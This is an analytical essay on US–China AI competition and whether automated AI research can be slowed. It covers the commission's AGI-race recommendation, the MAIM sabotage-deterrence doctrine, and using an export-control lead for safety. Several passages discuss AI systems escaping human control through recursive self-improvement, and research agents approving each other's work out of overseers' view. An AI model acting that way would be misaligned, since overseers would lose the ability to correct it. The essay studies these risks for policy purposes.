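# US–China rivalry and whether automated AI research can be slowed

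## What slowing automated AI research means, and the 2024 call for a national AGI race

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, code, test and improve other AI systems. Programmers have long used software to write software, but AI models now do parts of the job that used to need a trained researcher, such as running experiments, reading the results and choosing what to try next. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. A company can automate a good deal of its research without starting that loop, because people may still choose the direction, and experiments still take time and computing power however quickly a model writes the code.

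The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarizes a report in which Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, describes a possible full loop where only computing power would limit the pace of progress. Anthropic is unsure whether anyone could solve the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue what its developers intend) under those conditions. It fears that rare faults in one generation of models would carry over into the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them." This risk is the main reason people give for wanting to slow automated AI research.

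Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder. Writing code is only one part of research, but Claude has also become better at judging what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

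Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which said that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code entering the company's production software. This had made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not think it was yet twice as fast. The speedup is smaller than one might guess, largely because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes up half of a project, then even instantaneous coding can only halve the project's length, and the work people still do by hand limits the pace. This limit weakens as models also take over choosing experiments.

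### Pausing, slowing and diverting capacity

People who want to "slow down" automated AI research may mean any of three policies. A pause temporarily stops work on more capable systems. Slowing capabilities continues that work at a lower rate, for instance by testing for longer between training runs or limiting how much research AI may do unsupervised. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this "pacing". Diverting capacity moves computing power, AI systems and staff from capabilities to safety. A developer that did this might be as busy as before, with thousands of copies of its model looking for ways to detect deception in AI instead of ways to improve its performance.

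Even careful statements blend slowing down with pausing. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it would be good for the world to be able "to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. Moving some of the freed capacity to safety work would serve that purpose better, but neither a slowdown nor a pause guarantees that this would happen.

The difference matters because the three policies use up a lead at very different rates. A lead here means the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. Suppose the lead is 12 months and both sides are advancing at the same speed. If the front-runner pauses, the rival catches up in 12 months. If the front-runner drops to half speed, the rival catches up in 24 months, and at 80% of full speed, it takes 60. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months when the front-runner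 keeps a fraction *r* of its speed.

The calculation rests on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that the rival's speed does not depend on the front-runner's, but a rival that mostly copies would slow down too. The second is that lost pace does not compound, but under recursive self-improvement a small early loss could become a large one. Moving a fifth of a laboratory's computing power to safety would also not necessarily slow it by a fifth, and some safety work makes models more useful.

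### The argument from rivalry

The commonest objection to all three policies is that China would overtake the United States. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. China is racing to build the same systems.
2. A lead in those systems is decisive, so the country in second place cannot recover.
3. If the United States slows down, China takes that lead.
4. Nobody could check whether both countries were keeping an agreement to slow.

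The conclusion that America must not slow down depends on all of these assumptions. If China is not racing, the United States has no race to lose by slowing down. If a lead is valuable but not decisive, a country might accept second place for a while in exchange for safer systems. If the American lead is wide, or Chinese developers advance mainly by following American ones, the United States can slow somewhat and stay ahead. And if inspectors could verify limits, both countries could slow together. The argument is strongest against a long pause by one side and weakest against moving a modest share of capacity to safety work.

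Later positions each dispute or amend part of this argument. In their 2025 proposal for deterrence, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that a lead could be decisive and infer that rivals would sabotage the front-runner before it gained one. Amodei wants America to have a large enough lead that it can give up some of it to work on safety. Advocates of joint slowing dispute the claim that nobody could check an agreement. A 2024 proposal for a national race came before these positions and comes closest to taking the rivalry at face value.

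### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. Congressional leaders choose its members, and the commission can only advise. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a bulletin from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the commission as known for a generally hard line.

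All 12 members of the Commission voted for its *2024 Report to Congress*, which it submitted on November 19, 2024. The report makes 32 recommendations, and the Commission singled out ten as the most important. The first of those ten asked Congress to create and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI as good as or better than people across all cognitive tasks. The Commission's definition starts with that standard, describing systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher, since a system could equal a competent professional in every field and still fall well short of the best mind in each. It is closer to what most writers call superintelligence, AI vastly better than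 people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Congress would have needed to know which standard it was funding. Under either one, the program would end in fully automated AI research, since designing AI systems is itself a cognitive task, though the recommendation does not mention this.

The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, and funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Agencies normally depend on yearly appropriations, so this would let the government commit to construction that takes longer than a budget cycle. The Commission also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the top grade in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones, so applying the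 rating to chips or power equipment would let the AGI project get them ahead of commercial buyers.

The Commission did not specify a funding amount, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out, and it did not design the program. Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the program would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had both worked through contracts with industry.

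Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and then a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, explained the reasoning to Reuters. He said that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter of the Commission's report that contains the recommendation, makes an argument that matches his first point. It says that the country that leads in key technologies will gain power over its rivals and profit economically for decades, especially in fields where moving first pays off.

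The Commission mostly asserts, rather than argues, that a lead in AGI would be decisive. Its chapter explains why AI is valuable for productivity, new products, faster military intelligence and autonomous weapons, but none of this shows that reaching AGI first would be decisive. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and China, as the chapter itself recounts, built one by 1964. A defender of the premise could answer that AI is different because a front-runner with self-improving systems would keep extending its lead. That is a serious argument, but the Commission did not make it when it set out the recommendation.

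### Was China racing for AGI?

When the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched it for evidence for Helberg's remark about China. In its 793 pages, Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that America race for it.

The report does document a large industrial policy for AI. In 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player at the board game Go, the Chinese government issued a plan to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. Lovely pointed out that the plan's target for the industry, 1 trillion renminbi, is in line with market forecasts for ordinary AI and looks nothing like a bet on machines that outthink everyone. He also cited signs that Chinese leaders had begun to worry about AI safety. He drew a comparison with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians campaigned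 on a Soviet advantage in nuclear missiles that turned out not to exist.

Lovely also listed technical slips. The commissioners refer to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describe OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". The Commission's *Recommendations* page describes AGI that would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, where the report uses "surpass". These slips are embarrassing in a document proposing a national AI program, but the main problem is the missing evidence, since someone can get a product name wrong and still be right about the balance of power.

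The Commission's own findings on Chinese capability make the urgency harder to see. It reported that most experts thought the United States was ahead in generative AI, and that the country also led in advanced chips and total computing power. Industry insiders interviewed by the *New York Times* in February 2024 put Chinese companies at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said two years that April. The chapter also repeats the newspaper's finding that Chinese companies were relying almost entirely on underlying American systems. If so, the premise that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down was also doubtful, because Chinese companies that depended on American work would slow down too. However, by June 2024 some analysts thought that two Chinese models had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures.

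Kuiken gave the best reply to all this in the interview with Axios. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any moment, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. His argument was more persuasive because, by the time he spoke in February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American observers with a model much closer to the frontier than they had expected.

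This argument has some merit, because a government can hide a program and outsiders have little access. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), from a Shanghai news site, quotes the China technology analyst Denis Simon on why a Commission delegation got so few of the meetings it wanted in China in July 2026. He says Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in policy, and letting technology executives talk to it candidly would carry risk for little gain. With so little access, the Commission will not find much proof of Chinese intentions, whether or not the proof exists. Intentions may also matter less than Lovely's criticism implies, because a Chinese company that catches up for purely commercial reasons still closes the gap.

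Kuiken's reply is a good reason to watch China closely and have plans ready, but it doesn't by itself justify the race the Commission called for. The case for a race also assumes that racing when China isn't would do little harm, which may be false. An American crash program could persuade Chinese leaders to start their own, and it would leave less time to make the systems safe. And if Washington must always assume that China is further along than it looks, as it must under Kuiken's rule, no evidence could ever show that it was safe to slow down. Judging by what the Commission published in 2024, the claim that China was racing for AGI was a guess. That judgment doesn't take into account newer evidence about China's aims.

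### Safety in the recommendation and in the report

Both measures in the recommendation aim for speed, and neither concerns safety. The stated standard for the contracts is "a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", which gives contractors no reason to move capacity from capabilities to safety and some reason not to. The DX rating could also hinder safety research outside the project, because university groups and nonprofits need the same chips and their orders would wait behind the project's.

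A better version of the recommendation could have the government write safety tests into its contracts, reserve part of the computing power for alignment research, or delay the next training run until the last model had passed inspection. A single national project might even ease the competition that pushes American companies to hurry. The recommendation calls for none of this, though it doesn't rule it out.

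The report does discuss AI safety elsewhere, as a subject of diplomacy, in a short box. The Commission records that China attended the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, agreed the same month to hold talks with the United States on the risks of advanced AI, supported an American-led United Nations resolution in March 2024, and met American officials in Geneva that May. The commissioners call this "surface-level engagement". They contrast it with China's refusal to back an American-led declaration on the military use of AI, and its silence when a State Department official invited China and Russia to commit to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The box gives fair reason to doubt that Beijing would accept limits on military AI, but it does not cover whether anyone could check such limits, which is the subject of the fourth premise of the rivalry argument.

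Axios asked the commissioners about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way". His answer addresses who should own the system, but a system that escapes human control is no safer if it was built in America. Randall Schriver, the vice chair at the time, said he would worry more about complacency "as China surged ahead".

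### What became of the proposal

Congress does not appear to have created the program. In February 2025 Axios reported that Congress was largely occupied with budget legislation while commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials. More recent House work has addressed nearer-term problems. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) examined Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that they were already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as capable as the leading models. The joint report's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

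The Commission's focus also shifted. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. This body would combine offices that now handle export controls and sanctions separately. The Commission still argued that being first brings an advantage, but now mainly in quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commissioners on the power that the leader in quantum technology would gain, with artificial intelligence added in parentheses.

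By 2026 data had become the main theme. In August Kuiken, now vice chair, told Reuters that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation", according to 观察者网. The annual report came out on November 18 with 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) listed the report's main subjects as AI, chips and data security. The topics listed for the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include data and the hardware and software layers beneath AI, but not AGI.

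The Commission's staff paper from that March, *Two Loops* (2026), helps explain the shift. It still cites the 2024 definition of AGI, but argues that Chinese factories using open models generate industrial data that competitors cannot get, and that this advantage depends less and less on cutting-edge chips. This kind of rivalry has no single finish line. A slowdown at an American laboratory would not have created China's advantage, which would not obviously disappear if an American laboratory reached AGI first.

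The closest the US government has come to a Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Under it, the Energy Department is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform, train models on them, and use AI agents to speed up work in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The Commission wanted Congress to pay leading companies to build AGI before China did. The Genesis Mission instead came from the White House, centers on government laboratories, and uses AI as a tool for other sciences, so it could succeed completely without anyone having built AGI.

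## Deterring a rival's self-improving AI by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, less than four months after the Commission called for a race to AGI, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country's rivals would not let it win such a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, accepts the Commission's view that a lead in AI could be decisive. Because China and Russia can see this too, the three expect both countries to sabotage an American project before it secures that lead. They expect the United States to do the same if China pulls ahead.

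### Intelligence recursion and its two dangers

The argument starts from recursive self-improvement, which the authors call "intelligence recursion". They use the term only for fully autonomous AI research, not the AI-assisted research that companies do today. To show how fast a recursion could go, they imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies do the work of a million people. The authors suppose that this speeds up progress only tenfold, which leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks such as waiting for experiments to finish. Even then, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

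A speedup of that size would greatly extend the front-runner's lead. Suppose the front-runner is six months ahead and starts a recursion that makes its research ten times faster, while the rival's pace stays the same. Six months later, the front-runner has made five more years of progress and the rival half a year's, so the lead is now five years. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that either country would gain a dominant lead, partly because China was only about six months behind when they wrote. But a gap that small is reassuring only if nobody starts a recursion, or if the rival can steal the resulting models.

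Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see two dangers in self-improving AI. A government with sole control of such systems could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including some that neutralize nuclear arsenals. Or the people running the process could lose control of it, since AI systems would be designing their own successors with very little human oversight. Either outcome threatens a rival government's survival, so it doesn't have to work out which is more likely.

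### Why the authors reject a national race

The paper rejects three existing strategies. Leaving developers alone would do nothing to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. A voluntary moratorium would stop development, either at once or when tests found a hazardous capability, but the authors think it would collapse because militaries want such capabilities and neither side could check that the other had stopped. The third is a state-led race for a monopoly on superintelligence, and their example is the Manhattan Project-like program that the Commission recommended.

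They object that such a program assumes rivals will accept permanent inferiority or the risk of a shared catastrophe when they could act to prevent both. The program would also be hard to hide. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that leading AI projects need data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, for example.

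It is less clear whether superintelligence would bring dominance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. But a frightened government might act without being sure. Such a government would fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive AI advantage to threaten a rival country's survival. That fear could grow as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether such an advantage is technically possible.

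### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, each major power, including the United States and China, would warn the others that it will disable any AI project it sees as a bid for dominance. The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest responses gives the other side a chance to stop.

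The authors call this the default regime because it doesn't need a treaty. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and these projects are easy to damage because they depend on a few huge sites, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. Hendrycks and Schmidt made a more cautious claim, which is easier to defend, in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote only that they "expect it will become the default regime". In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why, apart from export controls, nobody had yet seen states threaten or sabotage one another's AI projects.

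This situation could easily lead to panic if left alone. To stabilize it, the paper proposes that governments tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. It also recommends that they build data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them. Finally, it recommends that governments learn to tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer services, at first by spying and later through inspections.

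Deterrence is one of three parts of the paper's strategy, alongside nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means strengthening the American economy and military through AI, including by making more chips at home.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reduces the case for MAIM to three claims, assuming the United States is the front-runner. The first is that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had artificial superintelligence (ASI). The second is that China would therefore attack American AI projects. The third is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a third world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70%, and each of the others about 60% if the claims before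 it hold.

Delaney predicts that threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. He also argues that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together, with the threat of sabotage still in place. His probabilities apply only to the prediction. Multiplying them gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. That seems too low by his own definitions. He counts the second claim in this calculation as true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so the chance of such a delay is already 42%, whether or not Washington then backs down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they imply that a delay is considerably more likely than a settlement.

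### Would the threat slow research or hide it?

If MAIM worked as intended, it would hold back recursive self-improvement on both sides without any agreement to slow down. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to the riskiest methods, so that developers have a reason to choose safer ones. For example, a company might keep people in charge of its research agents because removing those people could provoke an attack. It could still automate a great deal of its research. MAIM also doesn't move any capacity to safety work, and a developer that fears sabotage may use what it saves to pay for guards and backup sites.

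The threat of sabotage also gives developers a reason to hide their progress. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its AI sites, make its progress hard for China to judge, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes time and money away from research, and that a state which insists on it reveals its hostile intentions. Their point about time and money is fair, at least for a few years. Their point about intentions is weaker, because a company needs much of the same security to stop criminals from stealing its models. Delaney points out that someone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity, because it would prevent rivals from monitoring progress. Security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting in a foreign intelligence service.

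Fear of sabotage would probably restrain both countries while their research depends on a few large, visible sites. But it would also push them to spread training across many sites or protect it, and it would restrain them less as they learned to do so. MAIM could therefore delay self-improving AI for a while, but the threat would weaken the longer states relied on it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't want to rule out recursion forever. They imagine states eventually using that time to run one slowly, under the supervision of several governments, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. At a slow pace, people could study each generation of AI before letting it build the next, and a rival with its own inspectors on site would have less reason to attack. This would be a slowdown in the full sense, but it would need far more trust and verification than the threats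 that are supposed to lead to it.

### Could a rival see a recursion in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would often misjudge each other's progress. Chips and data centers are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much, as DeepSeek's surprising results showed in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report. Spies would need to watch many laboratories and sites, and this could raise tensions, since an agent who can monitor a project can also steal from it. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a new design and do nothing while China pulled ahead.

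Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals include transparency measures. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis had already found a circularity in the original paper's plan for transparency. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't credibly threaten to punish something they can't see without inspections.

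Automated research makes the problem harder because a company could start recursive self-improvement in a data center it already has, without new chips or buildings. It could assign more of its machines to research agents and let the agents approve each other's work, and the site would look much the same from outside. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback loop are arguably under way already, because coding agents now do so much AI engineering. Sparing data centers that only run consumer services would also be hard, since one site can answer customers' questions and run research agents at the same time.

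The evidence of a recursion is inside the company: how it divides its computing power, how many agents are working on the next model, and whether people still review the agents' work. If security is as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja say, a foreign intelligence service could find this out. So Arnold's objection is very strong against a scheme that relies on counting chips and buildings, but weaker against one that has a source inside the company. However, the company can tighten its security at any time, and the rival would then have to guess whether a recursion was under way.

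### Where the red line lies

Even a well-placed spy would need to know which developments to report. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which a state could react. He sees only a short step from uses the proposal allows, such as autonomous programming, to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A developer can also advance in small increments, none of which seems worth a war. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code and is getting better at choosing experiments, and research like this may become fully automated gradually, with no identifiable date when it happens.

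Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through talks, and mild sabotage could serve as a warning. This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but the comparison favors their case because a power grid failure is obvious. Uncertainty about whether anything has happened is a bigger problem for deterrence than ambiguity about how much damage is too much.

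Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. Inspectors could see these more easily, and there would be more time to act, but such a line would also delay many harmless uses of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines might prove necessary, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

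### How long sabotage would delay a project

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined rival. Developers can replace a damaged model with a saved copy, and an attack on hardware is unlikely to reach all of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In policy exercises based on AI scenarios, Abecassis often saw teams playing the United States and China sabotage each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them.

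Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller of RAND argued in a 2025 commentary that a state that gives up its project to avoid an attack loses roughly what the attack would destroy, so it might as well continue and hope to escape attack. Mazarr restates this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

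Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a rival completely. Threats would steer the rival toward less risky methods, and it would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked. If it pressed on, others would know what kind of rival they faced. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for MAIM, since a project that sabotage only delays could still end in the dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

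If the goal is to slow automated research, though, a delay may be enough. If sabotage held both countries back equally, their relative positions would stay about the same and safety researchers would gain time. But the damage might not be equal, and a developer whose systems keep failing might cut safety tests to make up the lost weeks.

### The risk of war

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this sort of ambiguous nuclear threat as a successful deterrent. If it has protected the American power grid, it might also protect American data centers, and MAIM would then fail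 because China would be deterred from sabotaging them.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared the opposite, that both sides would be too ready to attack. They wrote that each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and both could go to war expecting to win.

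Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for the dangers of the race. They argue that a government that fears subjugation may attack whether or not anyone has proposed a doctrine, and that clear warnings with mild first steps would make a sudden war less likely. They also deny that sabotage is aggression, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor. Their reply shows that the danger exists without MAIM, but not that MAIM reduces it. Announcing a red line can prevent misunderstandings, but it can also pressure leaders to act because they would look weak if they let a rival cross it.

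Whether the risk is worth taking depends on one's views about alignment and nuclear war. Delaney explains that someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks nuclear war is likely and gives alignment a better chance of being solved would not.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

MAD works because each side can retaliate after a first strike, so neither gains by attacking. A simple model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how strong this restraint is. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the up-front cost. A first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With a 10% chance of success, and ignoring the up-front cost, the prize would have to be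 worth more than nine times the damage. The model has no such restraint in the AGI race, because waiting is not safe for anyone. If the leader succeeds, the follower is left with almost nothing, and if the leader loses control, both are ruined.

MAIM tries to supply the missing restraint by making the attempt fail. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of MAD, since the nuclear peace rested on first strikes being futile and MAIM depends on being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the difference. They say they used the parallel with MAD for teaching, and that American action against Iran's nuclear program is a better comparison. MAIM therefore doesn't need retaliation, or even certainty about who carried out an attack. That answers several objections from Wildeford and Delaney, who had compared MAIM with MAD point by point. But it also gives up the most reassuring part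 of the comparison with MAD, and Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

Nuclear strategy can also support the opposite policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues in which states would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked essential AI infrastructure. Such threats would protect data centers, whereas MAIM keeps them vulnerable. Rival AI powers could coexist because neither would dare to attack the other's data centers.

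### Alternatives from 2026

More recent proposals from RAND also favor protecting AI projects. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's projects, while dispersing and hardening their own. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment that gives one country complete dominance. If he is right, there is little reason for a preventive attack. But his plan would protect the front-runner just when its rival had most reason to stop it if recursive self-improvement could turn a six-month lead into a five-year one.

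In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller also favor resilience, along with defenses against whatever new military capabilities AI gives an adversary. Their strategy is less provocative than MAIM because it doesn't try to win the race or restrict its pace, and Mazarr's pledge would also remove one motive for secrecy. But if a hardened AI industry no longer feared attack, the threat of sabotage would stop restraining automated research, and neither proposal offers another outside check. Mazarr would even have the United States keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

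## Using a lead over China to make room for safety

Dario Amodei accepts that China could overtake the US if the US slowed down. He proposes lengthening the American lead and then using part of it for safety. Export controls, the US limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, would hold Chinese developers back. American companies could then slow down without losing their lead, and nobody would have to threaten a data center. How much time they would gain depends on how long the lead is, how well the controls work, and whether American companies would slow down together.

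### Why cheap training did not make chips less important

In the winter of 2024–25 DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and it reported spending only about $6 million to train one of them. In January 2025 Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that restricting chips was still worthwhile, even though DeepSeek's low spending seemed to suggest that good models need few chips.

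Amodei argues that AI companies put their savings from cheaper training into better models, because better models are worth so much. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, and he guessed that this cuts the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold each year. A company that can train last year's model for a quarter of the price spends the same money, or more, on a better one. Cheaper training therefore makes every chip more useful, and the company with the most chips still comes out ahead.

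Amodei also thought people had exaggerated DeepSeek's achievement. He estimated that it had matched American models 7 to 10 months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual yearly decline. DeepSeek also had a lot of chips, reportedly about 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many.

He wrote that the next stage, AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while, and they might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI. He thought smuggling would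 not close the gap, because a country can hide $1 billion worth of chips but not $100 billion worth.

This is a good argument about who will have the best model at any given time. It is weaker if the worry is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a dangerous weapon, because falling costs let a country with fewer chips reach that level too. At Amodei's rate, a developer with a tenth of the front-runner's computing power would reach it about 20 months later.

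By 2026 the world resembled neither of his scenarios. In a policy paper that May, Anthropic said democracies had a substantial lead in computing power. According to The Decoder, the paper cited an analysis that put the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's total computing capacity at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese laboratories were close to the frontier. Anthropic blamed smuggled chips, rented computing power in foreign data centers, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). According to tokenfeed, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

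Anthropic took this as a reason to tighten the controls. Its representative Chhabra (2025) had told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* credited the controls with much of the American lead. The controls may well have widened the lead, but the large gap in chips has not produced an equally large gap in models. Chip controls also don't stop a spy from stealing a finished model, although a country short of chips could run fewer copies of it.

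### How long the lead is

One way to measure the lead is to take a new Chinese model, find an American model of similar ability, and count the months between them. Amodei arrived at 7 to 10 months by comparing when DeepSeek's model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were trained. He called such comparisons a crude average, because one model can match another in mathematics and be well behind it in practical coding. They also miss models that companies have not released. Others count from release dates, which understates the lead of a developer that tests its models for longer before releasing them.

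Estimating the lead by counting chips gives larger numbers. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's 4%, they would be more than two years behind at Amodei's fourfold yearly gain. But they also have Nvidia chips and can learn from American models, so this estimate is a better guide to what perfect controls might achieve than to the current lead.

Observers who visit Chinese companies may conclude that the lead is much smaller. Sebastian Mallaby returned from four Chinese cities in the spring of 2026 convinced that the race was tied and that companies were getting around the controls by renting capacity abroad, according to a summary of his *New York Times* essay in financialradars' *Op-Ed* (2026). By July, Anthropic was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The House committee's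 finding that open Chinese models nearly match the leading ones also suggests a smaller lead.

This evidence suggests that the US lead in late 2026 is somewhere between almost nothing and perhaps a year. Longer estimates mostly reflect hopes. For example, the lead of 12 to 24 months that tokenfeed reports comes from the better of two scenarios Anthropic imagined for 2028, in which Washington has closed the loopholes and outlawed distillation.

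### Why Amodei came to favor slowing

Amodei came to support using the lead to make room for safety. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that one argument against AI legislation was "absolutely correct": if America slowed itself down, China would jump ahead. By September 2026, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had decided that American companies must slow down anyway.

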